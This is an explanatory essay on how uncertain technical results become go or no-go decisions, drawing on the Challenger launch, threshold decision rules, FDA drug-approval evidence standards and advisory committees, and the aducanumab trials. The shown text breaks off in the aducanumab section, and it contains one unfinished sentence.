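# How technical evaluation results become go or no-go decisions

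## How uncertain results are turned into a yes or no

A go or no-go decision settles whether something may proceed, such as a new medicine, a bank's dividend, a dam or an AI model. The decision maker, the person or body that says yes or no, has usually not done the technical work. Specialists run the trials, simulations or tests and report findings that are uncertain and often measured on several scales. The decision maker must then turn these findings into a yes or no. Usually there is a threshold, a point on a numerical or verbal scale whose crossing should change the decision. There may also be a decision rule, which states how to get from results to an answer, including who decides and what happens when results conflict. The decision can still be a false go, which lets through something that should have been stopped, or a false stop, which blocks something that should have gone ahead.

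On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the sections of each booster, and cold made them stiff and slow to close the gap. The coldest launch so far, with the O-rings at 53°F, had let the most soot past the seals, so the engineers wanted no launch below that temperature. Someone on the conference call objected that a launch at 75°F had let soot through as well. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the managers that night compared temperatures only across the flights that had suffered O-ring damage, and those flights show no pattern. A pattern appears when the undamaged flights are included, because damage occurred on only 3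 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above but on all 4 flights at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300.

The engineers had not made that comparison either, and they could not quantify their concern when others on the call asked them to. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled at Thiokol's recommendation not to launch but would not go against it. Thiokol's managers left the call for half an hour. One of them told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company then recommended launch. A joint in the right booster failed, and the seven people aboard died. Lund later told the Presidential Commission, "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." Four senior officials,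 including the launch director, testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections before the launch.

The burden of proof, which determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive, shifted on that call. Contractors normally had to show that their hardware was ready. Lund and Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who argued hardest against launching, both said that Thiokol now had to show that it was not. Because the data were inconclusive, they led to a no under the usual rule and a yes under the reversed one.

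The same hearings included a dispute about margin, which is how far a result lies from the threshold, given the uncertainty of the result. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, had spoken of a "wide margin". Seals had held in tests with 0.125 inches cut away, and the worst erosion in flight on that type of joint was 0.053 inches, so the margin was a factor of more than two. A questioner pointed out that earlier reviews had set a predicted worst case of 0.090 inches against a demonstrated limit of 0.095, which is a margin of about 5%. Both calculations are correct, but Mulloy's used the worst erosion seen so far, while the questioner's used the worst that analysts expected. Neither measured what the engineers feared that night, which was that a seal would close too slowly in the cold.

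The decision also depends on the baseline, which is what would happen, or what could be done, without the thing being judged. Here the baseline was a later launch. Thiokol's first advice that evening was to wait until noon or the afternoon. Mulloy replied that with a 53°F limit NASA might not launch until April. The testimony does not show anyone settling whether a no meant a delay of half a day or of a season, which would be different decisions.

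### The simplest decision rule

Suppose that going ahead gains B if the thing turns out to be safe and loses L if it turns out to be harmful. Stopping leaves the world at the baseline, which counts as zero. If p is the probability of harm, going ahead is worth on average

(1 − p) × B − p × L

This is above zero when B is greater than p × (B + L), so the rule is to go only if p is below B/(B + L). With B = 1 and L = 19, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%.

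Medicine has used a version of this rule for decades. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes the classic form, developed by the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. A doctor treats a patient when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who is ill and H is the net harm of treating someone who is not. Equivalently, the doctor treats when the probability that the patient is well, and so can only be harmed by treatment, is below B/(B + H). This is the rule above with H in place of L.

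The line therefore reflects a judgment about how bad one kind of error is compared with the other, rather than a fact about the product. A 5% line means that proceeding with one harmful product is as bad as forgoing the gains from 19 safe ones, and anyone who disagrees with that comparison should draw the line elsewhere. Djulbegovic and colleagues allow for such differences by letting the patient weigh the harm. Someone who minds a treatment's side effects twice as much as the standard calculation assumes should require twice the probability of disease before accepting it.

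They also describe how the same factor can be counted twice. Doctors often define a disease by the event that treatment should prevent, such as a second blood clot, and then count the clot in both the probability and the loss. An assessor in another field can easily make the same mistake by lowering p because any harm would probably be mild, and then lowering L for the same reason.

### Deciding now, waiting, and going in stages

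The probability p is itself an estimate, but uncertainty about it doesn't change the decision if the choice comes only once, with no chance to wait or learn more. The formula is linear in p, so only the average matters. Suppose analysts are sure that one product has a 4% probability of harm, and think the probability for another is either 0% or 8%, with even odds. Both average 4%, which is under the 5% line, and with B = 1 and L = 19 each product is worth 0.96 − 0.76 = 0.20.

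Many people trained in statistics find it hard to accept that the option with the better estimate should be chosen even when the difference is not statistically significant. Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues (2023) defend this in *Decision curve analysis* with the example of a statistician who must take one of two buses to catch a train. One bus has arrived in time on 70% of trips and the other on 67%. The statistician should take the first bus, even though the difference could easily be chance. Insisting on significance first would leave patients with the worse option while more data are collected, which the paper illustrates with a hypothetical model that helps doctors choose whom to biopsy for prostate cancer. At the usual risk threshold, the model would spare a net 9 in every 100 men a biopsy. Showing that this gain is significant would take a study four or five times as large as the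 600-patient one in the example, and at a stricter threshold even 250,000 patients would probably not be enough.

That argument seems right if B, L and p are estimated honestly and completely. When the people who supply the estimate also want a yes, the average may be biased toward yes, and requiring strong evidence is a crude way to correct for that bias.

The spread starts to matter once the decision maker can learn something before committing. Suppose a further test would reveal the true probability of harm. The test is worthless for the product known to be at 4%, but useful for the one that is equally likely to be at 0% or 8%. If the answer is 0%, going ahead gains 1. If it is 8%, going ahead would lose 0.60 on average, so the decision maker stops and gets zero. The average result is 0.50 with the test and 0.20 without it, so the test is worth running if its cost, including the delay,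 is less than 0.30.

A team can also learn by releasing the uncertain product in stages, first to a tenth of the users and then to the rest only if the results are good. The first stage is worth 0.02 and the second 0.45, for a total of 0.47. This assumes that a tenth of the users bring a tenth of the gain or loss, and that the first stage reveals which it will be. If even a small release can cause the whole harm, releasing in stages offers no protection.

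Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, define two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower threshold, the doctor withholds treatment. Above the upper one, the doctor treats without testing. A test is worth its risks only when the probability falls between the two. A medical text from the National Academies Press describes a test that would fail this standard for many patients. An abnormal exercise test puts the probability of disease at 98%, and a normal one still leaves it at 76%. If 76% is already enough to justify treatment, the test cannot change the decision.

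The case for waiting is stronger when a decision is irreversible. In its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, the OECD uses the term quasi-option value for the value of what one learns by delaying such a decision. Delay has this value only when the outcome is uncertain, the decision cannot be reversed, and there is a real chance of learning more by waiting.

Delay can also do irreversible harm. *Putting the substance in substantial evidence* (Krebs, Bubela and colleagues, 2025) compares the harm and benefit of waiting, using an invented drug that cures an estimated 65% of patients, against 55% for the existing treatment. There are 500 patients a year, and a cure is worth ten years of good health. If the regulator holds the drug back for a two-year study, the patients who wait lose 127 years of good health in total. The better-informed choice afterwards saves about 435 years across 5,000 patients,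 so the regulator should wait. The 435 comes from only ten random draws and is purely illustrative. The 127 is based on the assumption that each waiting patient loses a tenth of a year of health per year of delay, which fits an illness that the drug can still cure later. If patients who miss the drug miss it for good, 900 people lose nearly 0.9 years each, close to 800 years in total, and the regulator should approve the drug at once.

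Krebs and colleagues also count approval on condition of further research as a separate option. It avoids delaying approval until the research is done, but it slows the research, because few patients will join a trial of something they can already get.

### What a bare pass leaves out

Now suppose the decision maker receives only the word "pass", without a probability. A product with a 0.5% probability of harm and one with a 4.9% probability both pass a 5% threshold. The table gives the average value of going ahead with each product, for a reader who puts L at 19 and for one who puts it at 99, with B = 1 throughout.

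| Probability of harm | Reader with L = 19 | Reader with L = 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | +0.90 | +0.50 |
| 4.9% | +0.02 | −3.90 |

The reader with L = 99 has a threshold of 1% and should accept only the 0.5% product, but cannot tell from the word "pass" which product that is. If the two kinds are equally common, a passing product has an average probability of harm of 2.7%, so this reader's best policy is to refuse every product, including the good ones. The reader with L = 19 gets the right verdict both times but cannot see that one of them was close.

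A coarser report that could be produced from the full one can never serve any reader better than the full one, whatever that reader's gains and losses, because anyone with the full report can ignore the detail and act on the summary. The statistician David Blackwell proved the general form of this in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). He calls one experiment more informative than another if, in any decision problem, a decision maker can achieve with it every result they could achieve with the other.

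The converse is harder to prove. If one report serves every reader at least as well as another, then the other can be produced from it by adding randomness. QuantEcon's teaching text *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* states the condition this way. Blackwell's first paper proved this for two possible states of the world, and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gave a general proof. Many pairs of reports cannot be ranked this way. For example, a one-page summary that gives the margin and one that gives the objections may suit different readers.

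The shuttle programme is a clear example of how results can lose detail as they are summarised for decision-makers. After the 53°F flight in January 1985, an 18-page briefing included a warning that low temperature made it more likely that hot gas would get past the seals. The Presidential Commission found that, for the top-level review that February, the briefing had been reduced to one chart, which listed the risk as acceptable and did not mention temperature.

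People write coarse reports because real readers, unlike Blackwell's, have limited time and don't act alone. The readiness paperwork for Challenger's last flight was several inches thick, and someone had to summarize it. A threshold fixed in advance also lets outsiders check whether the decision followed it, and Krebs and colleagues expect clearly defined rules to make regulators easier to hold to account.

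A reader with a motive can always find something in a full report to use for special pleading. Vickers and colleagues observe that calls for further research have long served to delay curbs on tobacco and pollution. A fixed line prevents this as long as the people under pressure cannot move it. In the shuttle programme, Mulloy placed a formal launch constraint on the boosters in July 1985 because of O-ring erosion, but he also had the authority to waive it. The Commission counted six waivers in a row before Challenger's last flight. The two tiers of management above his centre did not know that the constraint existed.

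### Ten tests and twenty attempts

Reports often consist of a list of test results, and two calculations should change how a reader interprets them.

If a harmless product goes through ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of no alarm is 0.95^10, or about 60%. A rule that stops a product on any alarm will therefore wrongly stop about 40% of harmless products. That share is lower if the false alarms tend to occur on the same products, and it falls to 5% if they always do.

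An obvious remedy is to repeat any test that gives an alarm and stop only if the repeat agrees. This reduces the chance of a false stop from 40% to about 2.5%, but it also makes real problems easier to miss. If each test catches a real problem 80% of the time, requiring two alarms in a row catches it only 64% of the time. Whether fewer false stops justify more false gos again depends on B and L.

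The other calculation sets an upper limit on the true success rate when every attempt to make something go wrong has failed. If the true rate were 14%, twenty straight failures would still happen about 5% of the time, so at the usual 95% confidence level, twenty failures are compatible with any rate up to about 14%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a simple formula for such limits because it also works at other confidence levels; at 99%, the limit for twenty attempts rises to about 21%. For samples above 30, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives a shortcut, three divided by the number of cases. Getting the limit down to 1% at 95% confidence therefore takes about 300 attempts without a success. The same text also raises the question of how thoroughly anyone looked, which no formula covers.

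A success rate of 14% can also matter more than it seems to, because someone who can try ten times has a nearly 80% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent.

Mulloy told the Commission that the shuttle had flown successfully 24 times under the existing launch criteria. Even with no losses in 24 flights, the true loss rate could have been as high as about 12% per flight. That limit applies only to flights like the earlier ones, and none of those had launched in such cold weather.

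### Combining several measures

When a decision depends on several measures, the results have to be combined. One method is a must-pass list, on which a single failure means no. Another lets good results offset bad ones by adding them up on a common scale. A third is to have a person look at all the results and make an overall judgment. The choice of method can determine the decision. If the pass mark is 50, a product that scores 90, 90 and 20 out of 100 fails a must-pass list but passes on its average of 67.

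For the Challenger launch, NASA used a must-pass list called the launch commit criteria. Good results elsewhere could not make up for a failed item on such a list, but some items were only advisory. The launch went ahead even though the weather in the area where ships were to recover the boosters was outside its limits. A must-pass list also can't catch problems it doesn't cover. This one had no entry for the temperature of the joints, so Mulloy could say correctly that the launch violated nothing on it. On the morning of the launch, an inspection crew measured about 8°F on the lower part of the right booster but did not report the reading, because no criterion covered surface temperature. Making a list longer has a drawback too, since every noisy item added is another chance of a false stop.

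The B and L rule offsets harms with benefits, as does decision analysis in general, which tries to put every benefit and harm on one scale. This makes sense where the benefits really can make up for the harms. Thiokol's final case for launching relied partly on offsetting, since the company argued that the secondary O-ring would seal if the primary one failed to. But NASA had officially classed the joint as a part without a backup since December 1982, so its own rules had already ruled out counting the secondary O-ring as an offset.

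The managers who approved the Challenger launch relied on overall judgement, as did the engineers who advised waiting for 53°F. Boisjoly admitted that he could not quantify his concern, which came from what he saw when he inspected the recovered boosters. Only judgement could have taken into account a danger that was not on the list of criteria and was too poorly measured to include in a score. Boisjoly also defended managers' right to decide after hearing their engineers. According to the hearings, the problem was how they used that right. Four managers made the final decision without polling the engineers, then returned to the teleconference with a handwritten page of reasons for launching.

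Between the analysis and the yes or no, a report can lose any of these:

- the margin, when "within limits" replaces the distance to the limit;
- the uncertainty, when "4%" may mean a firm 4% or an even chance of 0% and 8%;
- conflict between measures, such as the two kinds of test that disagreed, in Thiokol's records of August 1985, about how far the booster joint moved under pressure;
- assumptions, such as the conditions on leak checks, cleanliness and fit that a briefing the same month attached to the words "safe to continue flying";
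- dissent, which had shrunk by five in the morning on launch day to the news that some people at Thiokol had raised a concern and that the matter was resolved;
- the baseline, including what a no would really cost;
- the costs behind the line, meaning the B and the L that somebody chose, knowingly or not, by putting it where it is.

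## How the FDA approves or refuses a drug

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. A company tests its drug in patients and sends the FDA the results. Specialists at the agency check the results, and a senior official weighs their findings. The FDA then sends the company a letter. An approval letter lets the company sell the drug for a stated use, and a complete response letter explains why the FDA will not approve the application as it stands.

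The burden of proof is on the company. Congress put it there in 1962 by letting the FDA require "substantial evidence" that a drug is safe and effective, according to STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*. The FDA therefore refuses a drug if the evidence is inconclusive, the same rule that was supposed to apply to the shuttle's contractors.

The threshold of substantial evidence is stated in words rather than as a number. The definition in the FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) calls for "adequate and well-controlled investigations" from which qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug does what its label claims. A well-controlled trial compares patients on the drug with similar patients who are not on it, usually by assigning people to the two groups at random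 and hiding who is in which. Without that comparison, a natural recovery or a doctor's optimism could be mistaken for an effect of the drug.

The law gives no number for how convincing a trial must be. The number in common use is a convention among statisticians.

### The arithmetic of one trial and two

Suppose a company tests a drug that does nothing. By chance, the patients who take it will do a little better or worse than those who don't. Before the trial starts, the statisticians set a threshold for the difference between the groups, in either direction, that a useless drug would cross only 5% of the time. This is a two-sided 5% test. In half of those cases, the drug would look harmful rather than helpful, so it has a 2.5% chance, or 1 in 40, of a favourable result.

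If a second, independent trial must also succeed, the chance falls from 1 in 40 to 1 in 1,600 (1/40 × 1/40). Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, give these figures as 250 in 10,000 and 6 in 10,000. Vinay Prasad was then in charge of vaccines and other biological products at the FDA, and Martin Makary was its commissioner.

Both figures give the chance that a useless drug passes. A regulator also wants to know what share of the drugs that pass are useless, which depends on what share of the drugs companies test work. The table assumes that a trial detects a working drug 90% of the time.

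| Share of tested drugs that work | Useless drugs among those that pass one trial | Useless drugs among those that pass two trials |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 2.7% | 0.08% |

Requiring two trials also raises the number of false stops. One trial misses 10% of working drugs, and requiring success in both misses 19%. Whether the extra protection is worth this depends on B, the gain from a good drug, and L, the loss from a bad one. The FDA's draft applies this reasoning to serious diseases without good treatments, allowing somewhat more uncertainty because rejecting or delaying an effective drug would harm patients so much.

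The figure of 1 in 1,600 applies only when the company runs exactly two trials. If it runs four and any two successes are enough, a useless drug passes about 1 time in 276. The FDA therefore looks at every relevant trial, and a well-run trial that rules out a meaningful effect can undermine successful ones. The trials must also be independent in more than the statistical sense, because two trials with the same design can share the same flaw. The FDA may therefore find two trials with different designs more persuasive than an exact repeat.

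A very large trial can pass the statistical test even when the drug's benefit is trivial, but the FDA also requires the benefit to be meaningful to patients.

### What the FDA now asks for

The FDA long interpreted "substantial evidence" as requiring two trials. Since 1997, the law has also let it accept one trial plus "confirmatory evidence". In February 2026, Prasad and Makary announced that this standard would become the default, and the FDA published draft guidance to that effect in June.

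Under the draft, a single sound trial can be enough if the company also has strong confirmatory evidence, usually from trials of the same drug in a closely related disease or of approved drugs that work in the same way. A company without evidence this strong needs a "highly persuasive" trial. Such a trial should cover a broad range of patients, measure an outcome such as death or irreversible harm, show consistent results across other outcomes and have few participants lost to follow-up. The early studies that justified starting the trial may then serve as the confirmatory evidence.

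The FDA can still recommend a second trial, for example when the first left out age groups that would use the drug or was too small to show that it is safe. The company may propose a better single trial instead. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, suggests that the FDA may now have to justify asking for a second trial. The company would still have to prove that its drug works, but the FDA would have to help justify how much proof is enough.

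The new default changes practice less than it seems to. The trade news site BioPharma Dive reports that more than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 reached the market with one pivotal (main) trial behind the approval. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that one had been the most common number of supporting studies since 2017.

Prasad and Makary argue mainly that biological knowledge can now supply some of the evidence that used to come from a second trial. Researchers often know what a drug binds to and can watch its effects on the body, so fewer drugs reach a large trial with little reason to think they will work. Prasad and Makary also point out that two badly designed trials can both give the wrong answer, and argue that reviewers with one trial to read will examine it more closely. They put the cost of a pivotal trial at $30 million to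 $150 million.

The table above can be used to check the argument from biology. If good supporting evidence raises the share of working drugs from 10% to 50%, the share of useless drugs among those approved after one trial falls from 20% to 2.7%. That is still about four times the 0.7% that two trials achieve with no supporting evidence. Prasad and Makary's example is imatinib, a leukaemia drug so effective that its arrival is visible in national death rates. It is a poor test of the policy because it would have been approved under almost any rule, and the number of trials matters most for drugs with modest effects.

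Makary has also argued, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*, a newsletter for regulatory professionals, that one trial can have the same statistical power as two. This is true if the trial is large enough and its threshold strict enough. Two trials together have a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing a useless drug and an 81% chance of passing a working one. By the standard approximation, a single trial can match both figures with about a fifth fewer patients in total, but only if its threshold is 1 in 1,600. The draft keeps 1 in 40 as the common threshold, warns that this may be too lenient for a drug with weak prior evidence, and allows a looser threshold in some cases. It gives no figure for the stricter or the looser threshold, and Arnold & Porter suggest that companies ask for examples.

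Other objections concern how the FDA will use this freedom. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer newsletter, calls for the same rigorous standards for every product. BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* reports a complaint that the policy contradicts recent refusals in which the FDA asked for more evidence. In *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), former senior officials said they were worried about how the agency had developed and announced the policy. Two agency sources told STAT that nobody had consulted scientific staff on the press release, while Makary said that the staff supported the change.

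Critics and supporters both think the complaint about consistency is the hardest to test, because outsiders can count trials but cannot easily check whether one trial was "highly persuasive".

 Under the old default, anyone could see whether a drug had met the rule or received an exception.

The guidance is still a draft, and the successors of the officials who wrote it will decide what happens to it. Makary left in May 2026, according to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026), and acting commissioners have led the agency since. The latest is Sara Brenner. *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reported her return on 1 December.

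### From a thousand pages to seventeen

When an application arrives, the FDA divides it among specialists. Toxicologists read the animal studies, and medical officers, mostly physicians, assess how patients fared. Statisticians check the company's analyses, clinical pharmacologists study the dose, and chemists examine how the company makes the drug. A cross-discipline team leader then combines the reviews for the director of the division that handles the disease. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the director of the office above that division usually makes the decision and signs the letter. This official can generally follow the clinical argument without help but has to rely on others for much of the rest.

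Slides from the FDA's *Public Meeting on Benefit-Risk Assessments in Drug Regulatory Decision-Making* (2017) show how much shorter the reviews get at higher levels of the agency. For liraglutide, a diabetes drug that the FDA approved in 2010, the toxicology review was more than 700 pages long and the medical officer's was more than 500. The team leader's review was 63 pages, the division's 45 and the office's 17. The drug lowered blood sugar, but studies in rodents pointed to a possible risk of thyroid cancer, and people within the FDA disagreed about whether the benefits outweighed the risks.

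The shuttle programme's summaries got shorter in a similar way, but the FDA publishes its review documents for approved drugs, so a reader who doubts the short memo can read the longer documents.

### The benefit-risk framework

In 2009 the FDA began to design a standard summary to explain its decisions to outsiders and help its own reviewers consider the evidence as a whole. Each of the summary's five rows lists the evidence and its uncertainties beside the reviewers' conclusions. Congress later required a structured framework of this kind by law.

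Nusinersen, which the FDA approved in December 2016, is a good example. It treats spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that destroys the nerve cells that control movement. The entries below summarize the FDA's account, except for the risk management row, which describes the drug's label.

| Row | Evidence and uncertainties | Conclusions and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | In the severe infant form, babies never sit unaided and usually die before the age of two. Milder forms exist. | The disease is rare and serious, which justifies flexibility about the evidence. |
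| Existing treatments | No approved treatment. | Patients have an unmet need. |
| Benefit | 21 of 51 treated infants (41%) reached set movement milestones, against 0 of 27 untreated ones. Early results from a trial in later-onset disease were also positive. | The benefit is clear and important, but most infants responded modestly or not at all. The drug is not a cure. |
| Risk | Few patients had taken the drug. Concerns included bleeding, protein in the urine and slower growth. | Experience with similar drugs partly made up for the small numbers. |
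| Risk management | The label warns of low platelet counts and kidney damage. | Doctors should test blood and urine before each dose. |

The result is well past the statistical threshold. Even if the true response rate without treatment were 10%, the highest rate reasonably consistent with 27 failures in a row, 41% would be well above it. But the reviewers were careful to explain what the 41% meant, noting that only 6% of the treated infants learned to sit without help and none could stand unaided or walk.

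A plain yes would have left out those limits and how far the approval went beyond the main trial. That trial enrolled only patients with the infant form of the disease, but the FDA approved nusinersen for children and adults with any form, relying on the second trial and on studies without a control group.

An outside contractor evaluated the framework using 43 applications and about 300 interviews. Three-quarters of the 104 FDA staff interviewed found it useful in at least one way, and most readers found it clear. The interviews measured opinions of the summaries but not whether the summaries improved decisions.

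### Words or weights

The framework has no rule for how much benefit makes up for a given amount of harm. European researchers have explored using numbers to make this comparison, notably in a European Medicines Agency project and a research consortium called PROTECT. In the usual method, assessors score a drug on each benefit and harm, weight each score by the importance of that benefit or harm, and add up the results.

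Suppose a drug prevents 10 deaths and causes 100 serious bleeds for every 1,000 patients. If assessors count a death as 20 times as bad as a bleed, preventing 10 deaths is worth accepting 200 bleeds, so the benefit outweighs the harm. If they count a death as 8 times as bad, the benefit is worth only 80 bleeds and they would refuse the drug. The decision changes at a ratio of 10, and anyone who knows this can check whether their own values would lead to the regulator's decision.

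Weights could also have clarified the dispute over liraglutide. Reviewers might have disagreed about how likely the rodent tumours were to predict cancer in people, or about how much cancer risk to accept in return for better blood sugar. Further research can settle only the first disagreement.

The FDA chose words because it regards the final balancing of benefits and risks as a qualitative judgement, even though it draws on numbers. It also thinks that words explain the basis of a decision more rigorously, and that a framework in words leaves room for calculations where they help. I find the claim about rigour hard to accept as it stands, since

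The phrase "the benefits outweigh the risks" can hide how much risk the FDA accepts for a given benefit, which a numerical weight would show. Using words instead of weights is easier to justify when nobody can estimate the quantities. For example, a precise weight on thyroid cancer would have added little while its probability was a guess.

Patients also differ in how they would weigh a drug's benefits against its risks. The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) acknowledges that the agency may refuse a drug because of its risks to patients as a whole, even though some patients would accept those risks.

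### Advisory committees and their votes

For some applications the FDA asks an advisory committee for its opinion before deciding. Members include physicians, researchers and biostatisticians, along with patient and consumer representatives. They meet in public, hear the evidence and usually vote. The FDA does not have to follow the vote. For example, it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after a nearly unanimous vote against it.

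The FDA usually follows its advisory committees' advice. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, found that the agency departed from that advice in 22% of 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, found that it departed from 12% of 298 votes by drug committees from 2010 to 2021. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* reports an agreement rate of 85% for 88 meetings in that period.

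The studies differ most on safety actions, such as adding a warning to a drug already on sale or withdrawing it. *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) reports that Zhang and colleagues found the FDA's decision differed from the committee's advice in 13 of 27 meetings on safety actions, and that the FDA took the less restrictive course in 12 of those 13. Daval and colleagues found a difference in only 3 of 26. Much of the gap probably comes from timing. Zhang and colleagues counted a safety action as not taken if the FDA had not acted within a year, while Daval and colleagues followed every vote until November 2022, so the FDA may often have followed the committee's advice after more than a year. The rate in the earlier study is also imprecise because it covers only 27 meetings, and its result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 31% to 66%.

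Whether the FDA or its advisory committees look stricter depends on when the decisions are counted. One year after the votes on new drugs that Daval and colleagues studied, the FDA had not approved 22 drugs that the committees supported and had approved 8 that they opposed. By November 2022, only 5 of the supported drugs remained unapproved, and the FDA had approved 20 of the opposed ones. Companies had often produced new evidence in the meantime, and the FDA rarely reconvened the committee to review it.

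High agreement does not prove that committees change the FDA's decisions. Daval and colleagues note that members may persuade the FDA, predict what it would have done anyway, or respond to a meeting it had arranged to favour the answer it wanted.

A vote also omits much of the discussion at a meeting. Zhang told Brennan that the study could not capture members who voted one way but expressed hesitation. An 8–5 vote and a 13–0 vote both count as a no, although the FDA was more likely to depart from a divided committee. What a vote means also depends on the wording of the question. The FDA asked whether it should delay approval of selinexor, a cancer drug, until results from a further trial were available. The committee voted 8–5 for delay, and the FDA approved the drug without waiting. A member could have voted for delay while believing that selinexor worked. According to the Pink Sheet's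 *US FDA, Advisory Committees Rarely Disagree*, the FDA says it pays more attention to members' reasoning than to the totals, which is sensible if the officials who make the decision read the transcript.

The FDA now uses committees less. Daval and colleagues counted 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said he wanted to move away from panels on individual drugs. But committees still met in 2026. In July, RAPS reported a meeting to vote on treatments for Duchenne muscular dystrophy and melanoma. The same month, a panel narrowly backed wider use of four peptides, although substantive evidence was lacking, according to *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026). RAPS reported that FDA staff had raised concerns about conflicts of interest before that meeting. In September the FDA (2026)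 began a national campaign to recruit new committee members, so it does not appear to be abandoning them.

### What the letter adds to a yes or no

The FDA approves a drug for a particular use, which the label defines. It can limit the drug to the patients who gain most from it, approve only a lower dose, or tell doctors when not to prescribe it. For the most serious risks, it can require a boxed warning, the most prominent kind, or a formal safety programme that may restrict how doctors and pharmacies supply the drug. These options often allow the FDA to approve a drug for limited use when it would otherwise have narrowly refused it. The limits and warnings also give doctors and patients who read them some of the detail they need to judge the drug by their own values. Researchers have tested a shorter summary, the drug facts box, for people who will not read a full label.

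The FDA can also require further studies after approval, to look for rare side effects or to find out whether a benefit lasts. This documents the remaining uncertainty and makes someone responsible for reducing it. Accelerated approval, a faster route for serious diseases, relies heavily on such studies. However, Krebs and colleagues expect them to recruit participants slowly once a drug is on sale.

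The FDA often approves a product that it first refused. Of the 48 new products in Zhang and colleagues' study that the FDA had declined despite a committee's support, 29 later won approval. A complete response letter lists the problems that the FDA found and usually suggests how to fix them, so the company learns whether it needs to run a new trial or only fix problems at its factory.

The FDA publishes its benefit-risk summaries only for drugs it approves, and for a long time it generally left companies to describe their own refusals. In 2015 Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA compared 61 complete response letters with the companies' press releases and found that the releases covered only 14% of the statements in the letters. Seven letters reported higher death rates among treated patients, but only one of the matching press releases mentioned this. In July 2025 the FDA published more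 than 200 past letters about drugs it had since approved, and that September it began to release letters about drugs it had not approved.

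## Aducanumab, a drug approved after two trials disagreed

Aducanumab (brand name Aduhelm) is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. The FDA approved it in June 2021, although one of its two main trials had failed and none of the agency's eleven outside advisers had accepted the main argument for it. Much of what outsiders know about the decision comes from *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), an investigation by the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce, which drew on internal minutes and emails.

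### Two trials with the same design

Biogen, the drug's maker, began the two trials, EMERGE (Study 302 in FDA documents) and ENGAGE (Study 301), a month apart in 2015. Budd Haeberlein, Aisen and colleagues (2022), many of whom worked for Biogen, report the results in *Two Randomized Phase 3 Studies of Aducanumab in Early Alzheimer's Disease*. The 3,285 participants had amyloid in their brains and either mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia. The trials randomly assigned them to receive a placebo, a low dose or a high dose by infusion every four weeks for about 18 months.

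The main outcome was a score called the CDR-SB. As *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease* explains, a clinician interviews the patient and someone who knows the patient, then rates six areas of life, from memory to personal care, at 0, 0.5, 1, 2 or 3. The total runs from 0 to 18, and a higher total is worse.

About two-thirds of participants carried ApoE ε4, a gene variant that makes brain swelling on the drug more likely, so carriers in the high-dose group at first received less than non-carriers. In March 2017, partway through the trials, Biogen raised the carriers' target to the full dose. ENGAGE had enrolled about 200 more people than EMERGE by then, so the change came too late for more of its patients. According to *Disease-modifying treatments in Alzheimer's disease*, 29% of patients in EMERGE reached full dosing, compared with 22% in ENGAGE.

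### The early stop and the reanalysis

The trial plan included a rule for stopping early if success looked unlikely. Once enough time had passed for about half the patients to finish, statisticians would estimate each dose's chance of a significant result at the end. If the chance was below 20% for both doses in both trials, Biogen would stop. To predict how the remaining patients would fare, the statisticians pooled data from the two trials, since identical trials should give similar results.

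At the interim analysis, patients on the high dose had declined 18% less than the placebo group in EMERGE and 15% more in ENGAGE. The two results largely cancelled out when pooled, and Biogen ended both trials on 21 March 2019. Separate predictions would have given the high dose a 59% chance of success in EMERGE and no chance in ENGAGE, and the EMERGE figure would have kept both trials going. Pooling was a defensible choice in advance, but nobody checked its main assumption, that the drug would have similar effects in both trials, before acting on the result.

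The trials had continued while the statisticians worked, so the final data set held 65% more observations than the one used in deciding to stop. The table also draws on *Avoiding future controversies in the Alzheimer's disease space* (Dickson, Hennessey and colleagues, 2023). A negative difference favours the drug, and the p-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if the drug did nothing. The low-dose intervals are approximations, calculated from the p-value in EMERGE and from the precision of the high-dose result in ENGAGE.

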